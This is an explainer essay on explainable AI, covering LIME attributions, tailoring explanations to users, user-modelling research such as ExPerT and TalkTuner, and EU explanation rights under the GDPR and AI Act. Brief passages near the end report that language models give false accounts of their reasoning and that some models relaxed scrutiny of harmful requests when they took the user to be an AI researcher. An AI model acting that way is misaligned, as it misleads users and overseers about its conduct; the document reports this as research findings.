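# Explaining AI to different people: user expertise, levels of abstraction, and machine concepts that humans lack

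## What it means to explain an AI system to someone

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. In this field, an explanation is information given to people so that they can understand, predict or contest what a system does. People need explanations because most modern systems learn their rules through training instead of having engineers write them. To build a system that tells abusive comments from harmless ones, for example, engineers write a training procedure that adjusts millions of numbers until the system's answers are mostly right.

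Some models, such as short decision trees, are small enough for a person to read. Nobody knows how to build a readable equivalent of a large language model, as Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, so people often have to explain the model after the fact.

### How a network gets from input to output

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Detoxify, for example, is a freely available classifier that flags abusive internet comments, and it is built on BERT, a language network that Google released in 2018. The program first splits a comment into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. It then looks up a list of numbers for each token. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two versions of the network. In the smaller one,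 each list has 768 numbers, and twelve layers rework the lists in turn. Each layer mixes information from the other tokens into every list, so the list for "good" in "good word" ends up different from the one in "good grief".

A network's activations are the numbers it computes at an internal layer while it processes an input. They change with every comment. The parameters, about 110 million multipliers set during training, stay fixed.

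BERT puts a special marker in front of every text, and the last layer's list of 768 numbers for that marker represents the whole text. For each label, such as "toxic", "threat" or "insult", the classifier multiplies these numbers by 768 weights learned for that label, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability.

An engineer can print out every number the model computes. A comment of 32 tokens yields about 295,000 activations over twelve layers, and the printout would be useless to almost anyone. Training adjusts the parameters only to bring the final answers closer to the right ones, and does not tie a given position in a list to a given meaning. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the same situation in Claude, the company's language model, which takes in words and produces words but in between computes long lists of numbers that people cannot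 easily decode.

Researchers can measure every quantity in a neural network exactly and repeat every experiment perfectly, yet they still do not understand the network. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) find this a strange position for a science. The variables that matter are generally not single activations or parameters, so researchers have to hypothesize what they are and then search for them, much as physicists did with subatomic particles.

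### One comment, ten weights

Most people who want an explanation of an AI system want to know why it made a specific decision, such as flagging a comment, rather than how the whole network works. This is called a local explanation, whereas a global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. The most common kind of local explanation is feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output.

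A widely used attribution method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It ignores the activations and experiments on the classifier from outside. LIME makes many copies of the comment, each with a random selection of words missing, and runs the classifier on all of them. Then it fits a simple weighted sum to the results, by looking for the word weights $w$ that make the following total as small as possible:

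$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w\cdot z'\bigr)^2$$

Here $f(z)$ is the probability the classifier gives the altered comment $z$, and $z'$ is a row of ones and zeros that shows which words are still there. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ is larger the more $z$ resembles the original comment $x$, so near-copies count for more. At most $K$ words can have a nonzero weight, which keeps the explanation short enough to read. A word's weight is the amount by which deleting it would change the probability, according to the fitted sum.

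Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, ran LIME on Detoxify, with $K$ at ten, to produce material for a study of how people's characteristics relate to their understanding of explanations. One of their comments grumbles that political correctness has retired the word "bastard", which had served perfectly well for centuries. These are its ten weights:

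| Word | Weight | Pushes towards |
|---|---|---|
| Bastard | 0.829 | toxic |
| perfectly | 0.030 | toxic |
| the | 0.021 | non-toxic |
| Where | 0.020 | toxic |
| good | 0.016 | non-toxic |
| Ah | 0.013 | non-toxic |
| political | 0.012 | non-toxic |
| is | 0.011 | non-toxic |
| centuries | 0.008 | non-toxic |
| used | 0.002 | toxic |

The other nine words have a combined weight of 0.133, less than a sixth of the weight on the first. Some of these small weights are probably little more than noise from the random deletions, since it is hard to see why "the" should count for more than "good". A human reader notices at once that the writer is talking about the word, not using it to insult anyone. A moderator who sees the table therefore has good reason to suspect that the network reacts to the word itself. But the weights apply only to this comment and its near-copies. Finding out how the network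 treats the word in general would require testing many more comments.

An explanation's fidelity, or faithfulness, is how accurately it matches what the model computes. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that only a complete description of the model could be completely faithful, so they settle for fidelity near a single input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model. Their stricter standard, explanatory faithfulness, also requires its intermediate steps to match the model's activations at each layer. LIME is designed only for behavioural faithfulness. Its weighted sum might closely match Detoxify's outputs for text similar to this comment without resembling anything computed in the model's twelve layers.

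A list of the words that influenced a classifier can be a useful explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of the held-out posts right. The attributions showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of which were in the atheism class. People who saw the list could tell that the classifier would fail on other text because they knew what the words meant. The same list would not have helped someone who read no English, although its fidelity would have been just as high.

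### A heart-disease network and three listeners

As an example, take an invented network that estimates a person's risk of heart disease. Its inputs are the thirteen routine measurements recorded for each of the 303 patients in the Cleveland Heart Disease dataset, a real dataset that *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) uses for a similar purpose. The network passes the thirteen values through two internal layers of 64 activations and outputs a single probability.

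One patient is a 58-year-old man with a resting blood pressure of 150 and a cholesterol level of 290. In an exercise test, his heart rate peaked at 118 beats a minute and he felt chest pain. His measurements fall within the ranges that *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) reports for the real data, which are 94 to 200 for blood pressure, 126 to 564 for cholesterol and 71 to 202 for peak heart rate. The network estimates his risk at 0.71. An attribution method gives a weight of +0.17 to the chest pain during exercise, +0.12 to the low peak heart rate, +0.05 to the cholesterol and −0.03 to a normal blood sugar reading.

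Three people need to know why the figure is 0.71. The engineer who maintains the network can understand the weights without further explanation, and will want to check whether they look sensible for other patients too. The cardiologist has to decide whether to act on the number. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a review of networks that read heart traces, notes that physicians may hesitate when they cannot tell whether a prediction rests on real physiology or on a quirk of the data. The patient may not know that 118 is low, or what the weight of +0.12 refers to.

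*Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes up the same attribution for a stroke or diabetes prediction separately for clinicians, patients and data scientists. This is tailoring, which means changing an explanation's content, level of detail, wording or format to suit its recipient and situation. Tailoring usually involves abstraction, which replaces a detailed description with a coarser one that keeps only chosen distinctions. For example, "Your heart did not speed up as much as we would expect during exercise" leaves out the 118, the 0.12 and the rest of the table, and keeps one distinction that the patient can use.

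### The questions of 2019

*XAI*, a short survey of explainable AI in *Science Robotics* (Gunning, Stefik and colleagues, 2019), starts by observing that every explanation depends on the task, abilities and expectations of the person who receives it. An intelligence analyst, a test operator and a policy-maker checking for fairness may each do best with a different type of explanation. When the survey appeared, it was still an open question whether machines should tailor their explanations to each user.

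Two of the open problems on the survey's list bear directly on the three listeners. One is whether systems should tailor explanations to particular users and take account of the knowledge those users lack. The other is how abstractions could make explanations simpler. According to the survey, people describe big plans in big steps, but getting a machine to discover suitable big steps by itself had long been difficult. The list also covers the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and the need to explain what a system is competent at as well as what it has just decided. At the time, according to the survey, there was no common way to measure whether explanations made a system any more intelligible to its users.

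The goals have since become more ambitious. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) want a language model to explain itself in conversation as a good teacher would, keeping track of what the user has and has not understood. Evaluation has lagged behind. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to sort 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, while only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve and only 11% included a user study. The count excluded conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. The same group also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Twenty-four used feature attribution, the most common method, and fifteen said they had trouble explaining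 the results to end users. The sample is small, and people who volunteer for such surveys are not typical, but the 2019 questions would lead one to expect this complaint.

### What people represent and what the machine represents

However it is tailored, feature attribution can only explain a model's output in terms of its inputs, while experts tend to think in higher-level concepts. Been Kim, a researcher at Google, gave Quanta Magazine (2019) the example of a doctor diagnosing cancer, who would consider the patient's age and any earlier chemotherapy and would find a model easier to understand if it used the same factors.

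Units of this kind are concepts. A concept is a distinction that a person or a network can use to group cases and act on them. For a network, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests of whether a pattern of activations represents something. If a pattern in the heart network represents poor exercise tolerance, one should be able to tell from the activations which patients have it. Erasing that information should make the risk estimates worse. Copying it into the activations of a fit patient should make the network treat that patient as unfit.

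Two overlapping circles can show what humans and a machine represent. One, H, contains everything humans represent, including their concepts and the knowledge and abilities that come with them. The other, M, contains the same for the machine. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) use this picture in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, a study of whether grandmasters can learn from a chess program. The picture goes back to Kim, whose 2022 ICLR keynote, *Beyond interpretability*, called for a language that would let people learn from AI.

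The overlap between human and machine concepts can be surprisingly large. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from its activations. However, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect that even concepts that seem shared will turn out to differ on closer inspection. For example, researchers once found a "sentiment neuron", a single activation that tracked the mood of a text fairly well. The label made it easy to forget that the activation need not match what people mean by sentiment.

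H also differs from person to person. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder (2023)* points out that a person's concepts depend on background and expertise. The cardiologist knows what a flat ST segment on a heart trace is, and the 58-year-old patient probably does not. Tailoring and abstraction can address that gap because the concept exists and has a name, so someone can either explain it or find a coarser one that the patient already has.

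The part of M that lies outside H poses a separate difficulty. Suppose the heart network sorts patients by a combination of measurements that no cardiologist has ever had a reason to single out. An attribution for those patients would still divide the credit among inputs such as heart rate and cholesterol, and would leave out the distinction the network used. Ribeiro and colleagues give a simple example. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of important patches can explain the label, because the tint isn't in any particular patch. People at least have a word for that tint. They have less to go on with move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and which astonished the commentators. Hewitt and colleagues say that no one has yet worked out the general concept behind it.

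People may be able to learn some of these machine concepts with effort and good teaching. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "alien concepts" only for those that nobody can effectively translate into human terms. They conjecture that networks depend on few or no alien concepts for anything important, and leave the arguments for and against this to later work.

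## Who needs an explanation, and what the law requires

People usually want an explanation because they have something to decide or do, and that depends on their role. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) distinguish an explanation's purpose, which is the reason someone asks for it, from its style, which covers the level of detail, the format and how freely the person can ask follow-up questions. Someone building a system may be looking for a bug or checking the training data, while a regulator wants to know whether the system meets the rules.

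### Four people and one risk estimate

The engineer, the cardiologist and the patient all had questions about the heart network's estimate of 0.71, and a regulator's inspector might have some too. Since the network is invented, the times below are rough guesses.

| Person | Question | What the answer has to support | Time available | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Does the network use the measurements sensibly, for this patient and for others? | Repairing or retraining it | Days or weeks | The same fault affects every future patient |
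| Cardiologist | Is there any reason to distrust the figure for this man? | Ordering tests, starting treatment or ignoring the figure | Minutes | A missed illness or a needless procedure |
| Patient | Why does it say I'm at risk, and could it be wrong? | Agreeing to treatment, correcting an error or getting a second opinion | Part of an appointment, then some days to think | He refuses treatment he needs, or accepts treatment he doesn't |
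| Inspector | Does the system meet its legal requirements? | Approving it, demanding changes or taking it off the market | Weeks or months | A dangerous system stays in use, or patients lose a good one |

The inspector needs to know how the network performs across thousands of patients, and whether it does worse for some groups than for others. An inspector would learn little about this from the weights behind a single estimate. The cardiologist needs to know whether this particular estimate is a bad one, and she can't tell that from good average accuracy.

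The patient will probably get the least technical explanation of the four, but he may know something that the others don't. Suppose that on the morning of his exercise test he took a beta-blocker, a common heart drug that keeps the heart from speeding up. The pill might account for his peak of 118 beats a minute. He would have a reason to mention it if the cardiologist told him that a low peak heart rate raised the estimate, but not if she told him only that his risk is high.

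When time is very short, even a good reason can delay action. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a US weather alert that reads "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" It omits the forecasters' reason for the warning and is short so that a wide audience can understand it and act quickly. Someone debugging a system, by contrast, can spend an afternoon on a long, technical report.

The same person can also need different explanations at different times, so knowing that a user is a cardiologist isn't enough to choose one. During an appointment, the cardiologist wants to know about one patient. If the hospital later asks her whether it should keep paying for the network, she will want error rates for the kinds of patients she sees. If someone whom the network rated as low-risk has a heart attack, she will want to examine that estimate in detail. Phillips and colleagues note that what people find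 meaningful also changes as they gain experience with a task or system. After two hundred patients, she may want to hear only about the unusual cases.

### NIST's "meaningful" principle

Phillips and colleagues propose four principles for AI systems meant to be explainable. A system should give reasons for its outputs, the people it addresses should be able to understand those reasons, and the reasons should correctly reflect how the system works. It should operate only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its answer. No company has a legal duty to follow these principles.

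The "meaningful" principle requires that the intended recipient understand the explanation, so the same paragraph could meet it for the cardiologist but not for the patient. Phillips and colleagues say that prior knowledge, experience and psychological differences affect what a person finds useful, and that developers need to consider their audience. This comes close to asking for an explanation fitted to each individual, but the principle itself refers only to "intended consumer(s)", and most of the examples concern groups such as developers and end users. A developer who wrote one good explanation for cardiologists and another for patients could reasonably claim to have followed the principle. Checking that claim would be harder, because any test of understanding has to adapt to different audiences, and in 2021 researchers were still working on how to do that.

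### A refused phone contract

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman, known in the judgment as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". But the information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good.

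An Austrian court decided in 2019 that the firm had not explained enough. The city of Vienna refused to enforce that decision, so CK went to court again. The judges asked an expert what the firm would have to disclose. The expert's list included the data about CK, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people would receive the same value. To let her check this information, the firm would also have to supply the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

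The Court of Justice focused on whether she could understand the answer. It held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. By that measure, a printout of a network's activations would fail too. The Court reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. It added that a complicated system does not free a company from the duty to explain.

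That last point could be awkward for a company that uses a large neural network, since its own engineers may be unable to describe the principles the network applies. But the Court also said the Austrian court could find it sufficient for the firm to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which does not require looking inside the network. For example, the firm might tell her that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, and a company can produce one by changing the inputs and running the model again, much as LIME does when it deletes words. Phillips and colleagues point out that counterfactuals need not reveal a system's inner workings, which also helps to protect intellectual property.

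Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company that makes this claim must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court also found that an Austrian law was incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied people access when that would endanger a trade secret. One automated decision may therefore require two explanations, a full one for the authority or court and a shorter one for the person affected.

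The ruling requires much of the content to be specific to CK. She must be able to understand which of her data the firm used, and a counterfactual would have to start from her circumstances. As for wording, the GDPR requires clear and plain language, "in particular for any information addressed specifically to a child", so a company has to consider what kind of reader it is writing for. But nothing in the judgment obliges it to find out how much CK knows about credit scoring, so a well-written template with her details filled in might be enough.

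### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, places its heaviest duties on two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first group, listed in Annex III, consists of uses in sensitive areas such as employment and law enforcement. The second consists of AI in products, such as medical devices, that are already covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

Article 13 covers what the developer of a high-risk system must tell its customers. Under the European Commission's published amended text, the system must be transparent enough for "deployers", the organizations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must also come with instructions that are "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers". The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances that could make it dangerous and, where appropriate, how well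 it works for particular groups of people. The developer has to write for a typical customer, such as a cardiology department, and does not have to adapt the instructions to each doctor.

Article 86 lets people demand an explanation when an organization uses an Annex III system to help make a decision that has serious consequences for them and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the organization must explain the AI's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". Unlike the right CK relied on, this right also applies when a human makes the final decision. It does not cover systems used in critical infrastructure, and it applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right.

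In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the AI Act's timetable, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 13 now applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, shows that the Act's general starting date of August 2026 did not change. Article 86 has no date of its own, so it formally applies already.

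Article 86 may be of little practical use for now, because it is hard to see whom a person could successfully challenge under it. The rules that determine which Annex III systems count as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The amended Act exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards or public authorities are meant to use them. Public authorities and their suppliers have until August 2030 to comply.

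The amendments also strengthen one regulator, the EU's AI Office. It can order companies to explain their AI systems and can question their staff during an inspection. A company that gives incomplete or incorrect answers risks a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. These powers cover only some systems, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same company and those in very large online platforms and search engines. An inspector examining the heart network would normally work for a national authority.

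The Act comes closest to addressing individual differences in its rule on staff training. Developers and deployers must support their employees' understanding of AI, taking into account the employees' technical knowledge, experience and education. But the amended text adds that nobody has to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of understanding.

### What the heart patient could demand

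Suppose the 58-year-old is a patient in an EU hospital. The ruling in CK's case covers only decisions based "solely on automated processing". If the cardiologist weighs the 0.71 estimate alongside her own examination, the decision is hers, and the ruling gives him no right to an explanation of the network. He could still ask for his personal data, which would include his thirteen measurements and probably the estimate. If software alone decided who got an appointment with a specialist, he would have a much stronger case for an explanation. A doctor who approved every recommendation without looking would be harder to classify, because in CK's case the duty to explain fell on the firm that calculated the score, even though another company had turned her down.

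Article 13 would help him only indirectly, by giving his hospital better instructions. If the network is a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment, the duty begins in August 2028. Even then, the Commission can limit it where the law on medical devices already offers equivalent protection. The exemption for older systems also applies.

Article 86 would not help him in the hospital if the network counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. It could help him if he applied for a job as a bus driver in 2028 and the company used a newly released version of the network to screen applicants. He might not be able to rely on the GDPR if a manager read each result before sending out the rejections, because a person would then be making the final decision. But employment is one of the areas in Annex III, so if he asked, the company would owe him a "clear and meaningful" explanation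 of the part the network played and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not specify to whom the explanation must be clear, so a letter that most applicants would understand might well be enough, even if he did not understand it.

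## How a system works out what its user knows

A letter that suits most applicants will still be unsuitable for some. To adapt it to each applicant, a company needs a user model, which is a system's record or estimate of what a particular person knows, wants and prefers. For the heart patient, the model might include a guess about whether he knows that a peak heart rate of 118 beats a minute is low for a man of 58.

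### Asking, testing and watching

The simplest method is to ask the user. The patient ticks "beginner" or "expert", and the system stores his answer. This takes seconds, but people can misjudge themselves and may not agree on what "beginner" means. A single rating also can't cover every subject. If the patient coaches cyclists, he may know a lot about heart rates but never have heard of an ST segment. The cardiologist knows about both but may never have seen an attribution weight.

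A test question gives firmer but still limited evidence. Suppose the system estimates a 30% chance that the patient knows 118 is low, and asks him whether it is high or low. People who don't know will guess right half the time, so a correct answer raises the estimate only to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5), or 46%. He would have to answer three such questions correctly to raise it to 77%. *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations* (Liu, Li and Briskin, 2026) proposes explanations that adapt while people use them, but warns that testing people along the way may disrupt the flow.

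The patient's questions are evidence of what he knows, and they take no extra effort from him. If he asks what an ST segment is, he probably doesn't know. If he uses the term correctly, that is weaker evidence that he understands it, because he may have copied it from his test report. Experts' questions can also mislead, because experts sometimes ask simple questions to save time.

A system can also estimate what users know from their behavior, such as what they click, how long they stay on a page and how they type. These estimates are usually weak. Someone who spends two minutes on a paragraph, for example, may be confused, fascinated or distracted.

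Finally, the system can revise its estimate after each piece of feedback, much as PONTE, a system that rewords explanations, updates its record of a user's preferences. But feedback is easy to misread. "Too long" may mean that the patient already knew it all, or that he is tired. He may also be happy with an explanation he has misunderstood. Liu and colleagues doubt that the memory features of current chatbots are good enough for this, partly because they may not separate what users know from what they have got wrong. If the patient says his heart rate stayed low because he is so fit, a chatbot might store that as a fact about him.

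### ExPerT: typing as a clue to expertise

*ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) combined self-ratings, the text of questions and typing behaviour. Forty students used a chatbot to research three topics: molecular symmetry, how operating systems schedule work, and company accounts. They sent 1,270 questions and, before each one, rated their knowledge of its topic from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert). A program logged every key press and release.

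ExPerT turns the typing of each word into twelve numbers. Ten are the averages and spreads of five timings, such as how long the student held each key and how long they took to press the next. The other two are the typing speed and the number of backspaces. ExPerT gives these numbers to GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, together with the question and ten of the student's other questions, each with the student's own rating. The model's instructions are to start from the student's usual level and normally move no more than one level up or down. Hesitation over technical terms can lower the estimate, but smooth typing alone can't raise it.

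The table shows how far, on average, the estimates were from the students' ratings. The figure for always answering "novice" can be calculated from the number of questions at each level.

| Method | Average error, in levels |
|---|---|
| ExPerT, with text and typing | 0.40 |
| Text only | 0.49 |
| Typing only | 0.79 |
| Always answering "novice" | 0.95 |
| Best earlier method, which profiles users from past conversations | 1.16 |
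| Random guessing | 1.60 |

Park and colleagues emphasize that ExPerT's error is 65.7% lower than the best earlier method's. But students called themselves novices on 651 of the 1,270 questions, so a program that always guessed "novice" would also have beaten that method. The earlier methods also seem to have worked without the students' own ratings, whereas ExPerT had ten of them. None of the baselines simply repeats a student's usual rating, so it is hard to tell how much of ExPerT's accuracy comes from knowing that rating alone.

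Data on how a user types seems to help a little. One self-rated expert asked the chatbot for "everything" about two scheduling methods. The text-only version classified this as a novice's request, while ExPerT classified it as an expert's, citing the smooth typing of the technical terms and a similar question among the ten examples. However, the text-only version was not instructed to start from the student's usual level, so some of the gap between 0.49 and 0.40 may come from the different instructions rather than the typing data.

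ExPerT is less accurate when the ten examples come from other students, because people's typing habits differ. A new user would therefore have to rate some questions before ExPerT worked well. Fatigue or an unfamiliar keyboard can also change how someone types, and the method could be unfair to people with motor impairments.

Since the students' ratings are treated as the correct answers, ExPerT will tend to reproduce the errors of students who overrate themselves. A nine-question quiz after the tasks gives some idea of how reliable the ratings were. In chemistry, self-described novices averaged 5.1 correct answers, while those who called themselves proficient or expert averaged 7.3. Self-ratings are therefore informative on average, but many individual students could still be badly wrong. The ratings also varied between subtopics of the same subject and changed within a session. Some students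 raised theirs as a topic became familiar or lowered them when they met a concept they didn't know. This variation is a good reason to estimate expertise for each question instead of once per person.

The system then adds the estimate to the chatbot's instructions so that novices get simple, concrete explanations and experts get dense ones. In the main study, tailoring raised students' average satisfaction from 3.71 to 4.36 out of 5, but the tailored answers were based on the students' own ratings, not ExPerT's predictions. To test the predictions, Park and colleagues invited 16 of the students back to judge new answers to 522 of their old questions. Untailored answers averaged 3.59, answers based on self-ratings 4.01 and answers based on predictions 3.98. The last two did not differ significantly, so a system that already has ten ratings from someone probably doesn't need to ask for more.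 Satisfaction scores can't show whether the students understood more.

### Estimates that nobody asked for

Language models also form estimates of their users without being instructed to. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such estimates in Llama-2-Chat, an open model from Meta. They trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of the model's activations, to predict a user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. To get training data, they had language models play users with assigned attributes in thousands of conversations. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations held back from training.

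These accuracies are weak evidence that the model represents its user. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier only on the words and letter sequences in the same conversations, and it scored 92% to 98%. The role-played users had made their attributes obvious in their messages. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its user.

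Chen and colleagues got better evidence by changing the activations. When they asked how to get to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they pushed its activations towards "low socioeconomic status", it replied that there were no direct flights. They also built TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows the four estimates during a chat, and tested it with 19 people. One man had not mentioned his gender, but the dashboard listed him as female and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. The estimate was wrong but matched how the chatbot was treating him, and the researchers saw this several times.

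After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Over all turns, they were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Participants also found stereotypes in the answers. Three got more detailed replies after they set their gender to male, and one noticed much shorter replies after changing the education or status setting. This is a serious problem for explanations, because a patient whom the system takes for uneducated may get less information, with no way of knowing what it left out.

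Asking the chatbot what it assumes may not help. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025), a study of how stereotypes shape these assumptions, cites earlier findings that language models do not acknowledge adapting their answers to such assumptions and tend to give false accounts of their reasoning.

Researchers later tried to read the estimates from real conversations. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave three open models a conversation and multiple-choice questions about its user, covering 13 attributes. They then trained a small add-on that compresses a model's activations into 128 numbers and passes them to a second copy of the model, which is not given the conversation. Training adjusts the add-on until the second copy gives the same answers as the first. Any information the second copy has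 about the user must come through those 128 numbers, so researchers can read and edit the estimate there.

Older probes, trained on messages in which users announce their attributes, scored 0.98 or more out of 1 on similar messages but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on them. The score measures agreement with the model's own answers, so a probe can score well even when the model's estimate of the user is wrong. Holmov and colleagues also found that the models share the default assumption that a user is male, European, middle-income and apolitical, though with little confidence in most of these attributes.

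### Replies in Russian to an English speaker

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, saved during training, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues investigated this at Anthropic before the model's release, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). In one conversation that touched on suicide and self-harm, the user wrote in English and mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian.

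Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced vodka, the most obvious cue in the prompt, with champagne. They also used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns activations into written descriptions, and its descriptions mentioned Russian at points in the prompt before the word "vodka". Claude processes text in order, so the word could not have affected those earlier activations. Claude had apparently inferred from subtler cues that the user's first language was Russian.

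Because the tool's descriptions can contain false details, the researchers looked for a consistent pattern. They counted how often each language was mentioned in the descriptions of five conversations, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each case, the language of the reply appeared in the descriptions long before the reply began, while other foreign languages hardly appeared.

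This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect a fault in the training data. Suppose someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the replies in the original languages. A model trained on an English question paired with a Russian answer could predict the language of the answer only from traces of Russian in the English. It would learn to guess people's native languages and ignore the language they wrote in. The researchers searched the training data and found such pairs. Retraining the model without them would be a more direct test, but the explanation fits the evidence well.

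### Letting people see and correct the estimate

The user who got a reply in Russian could see that something had gone wrong, but an explanation pitched at the wrong level is harder to notice. This is one argument for showing people what the system assumes about them. Participants who tried TalkTuner rated their wish to see the estimates at an average of 6.11 out of 7, and their wish to use the controls at 6.00. "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it," one of them said. Five preferred clicking a button to typing their details into a long prompt. All 19 participants had degrees and most were students or researchers, so other people may be less keen.

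The main objection is that this adds work. The students who tested ExPerT rated themselves about 32 times each, and few patients would put up with that. To correct a profile, people also have to notice a mistake and work out which entry caused it, possibly again each time the subject changes. Correcting a profile can also be unpleasant. One TalkTuner participant pointed out that a poor person might not enjoy having to mark their own status as "low".

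A simpler option would be for the system to show only the assumption that matters at that moment. The explanation for the heart patient could begin with "This assumes you know what a normal peak heart rate is", followed by a link for people who don't. He would need to follow the link only if the assumption were wrong, and he would never have to describe himself.

This would also reveal less about him. Seven of the 19 TalkTuner participants worried about privacy, and some of them expected advertisers to use their data. Typing records are particularly sensitive because they can help identify a person. Park and colleagues suggest keeping them on the user's own device.

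But deleting a stored profile does not remove the estimates a model forms about the user as it reads. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues) reports that models can recognize some authors from their writing style alone. Some models were less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they took the user to be a particular AI researcher.

Researchers can correct such an estimate inside the network, but only crudely so far. When Holmov and colleagues edited one attribute in Llama-3.1-8B, the model changed its answer about that attribute 78% of the time and its answers about the other twelve attributes 37% of the time. A patient who corrected his level of education might therefore unknowingly change the system's estimate of his income.

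## Choosing what to say, given what the listener already knows

Someone who knew exactly what the heart patient knows would still have to choose what to tell him. The network used thirteen measurements, and an explanation that covered them all would make it hard to pick out the two or three that matter to him. Researchers have proposed several ways of choosing, some precise enough for a computer to carry out.

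### Why this and not that

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. One of its main findings is that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of some alternative, called the foil, even if they don't mention the alternative. Miller's example is a program that identifies small creatures in photographs. If someone asks why it chose "spider" instead of "beetle", it can answer that the creature has eight legs and beetles have six. If someone asks why it chose "fly" instead of "beetle", it should mention the eyes instead of the legs, because flies and beetles both have six legs.

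The answer to the heart patient's question also depends on the foil. If he is comparing himself with a healthy man of his age, he needs to hear about his chest pain and his low peak heart rate. If he is comparing this result with last year's, and he already had the chest pain then, only the heart rate explains the change.

A system can wrongly guess the foil, the alternative the listener has in mind. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested explanations of why a software agent took one course of action over another. These explanations produced more trust than full explanations, but participants did not consistently prefer them, possibly because some had never considered the alternative.

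People also expect an explanation to give only one or two causes, and when they explain something themselves, they usually leave out what the listener already knows. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because of faulty seals. The explosion also required oxygen in the air, but an explanation can omit this because listeners already know it. In an experiment that Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone in a school fight, and then explained the assault to another person. They chose different causes depending on whether they thought this person already knew about George's character or about the circumstances of the fight.

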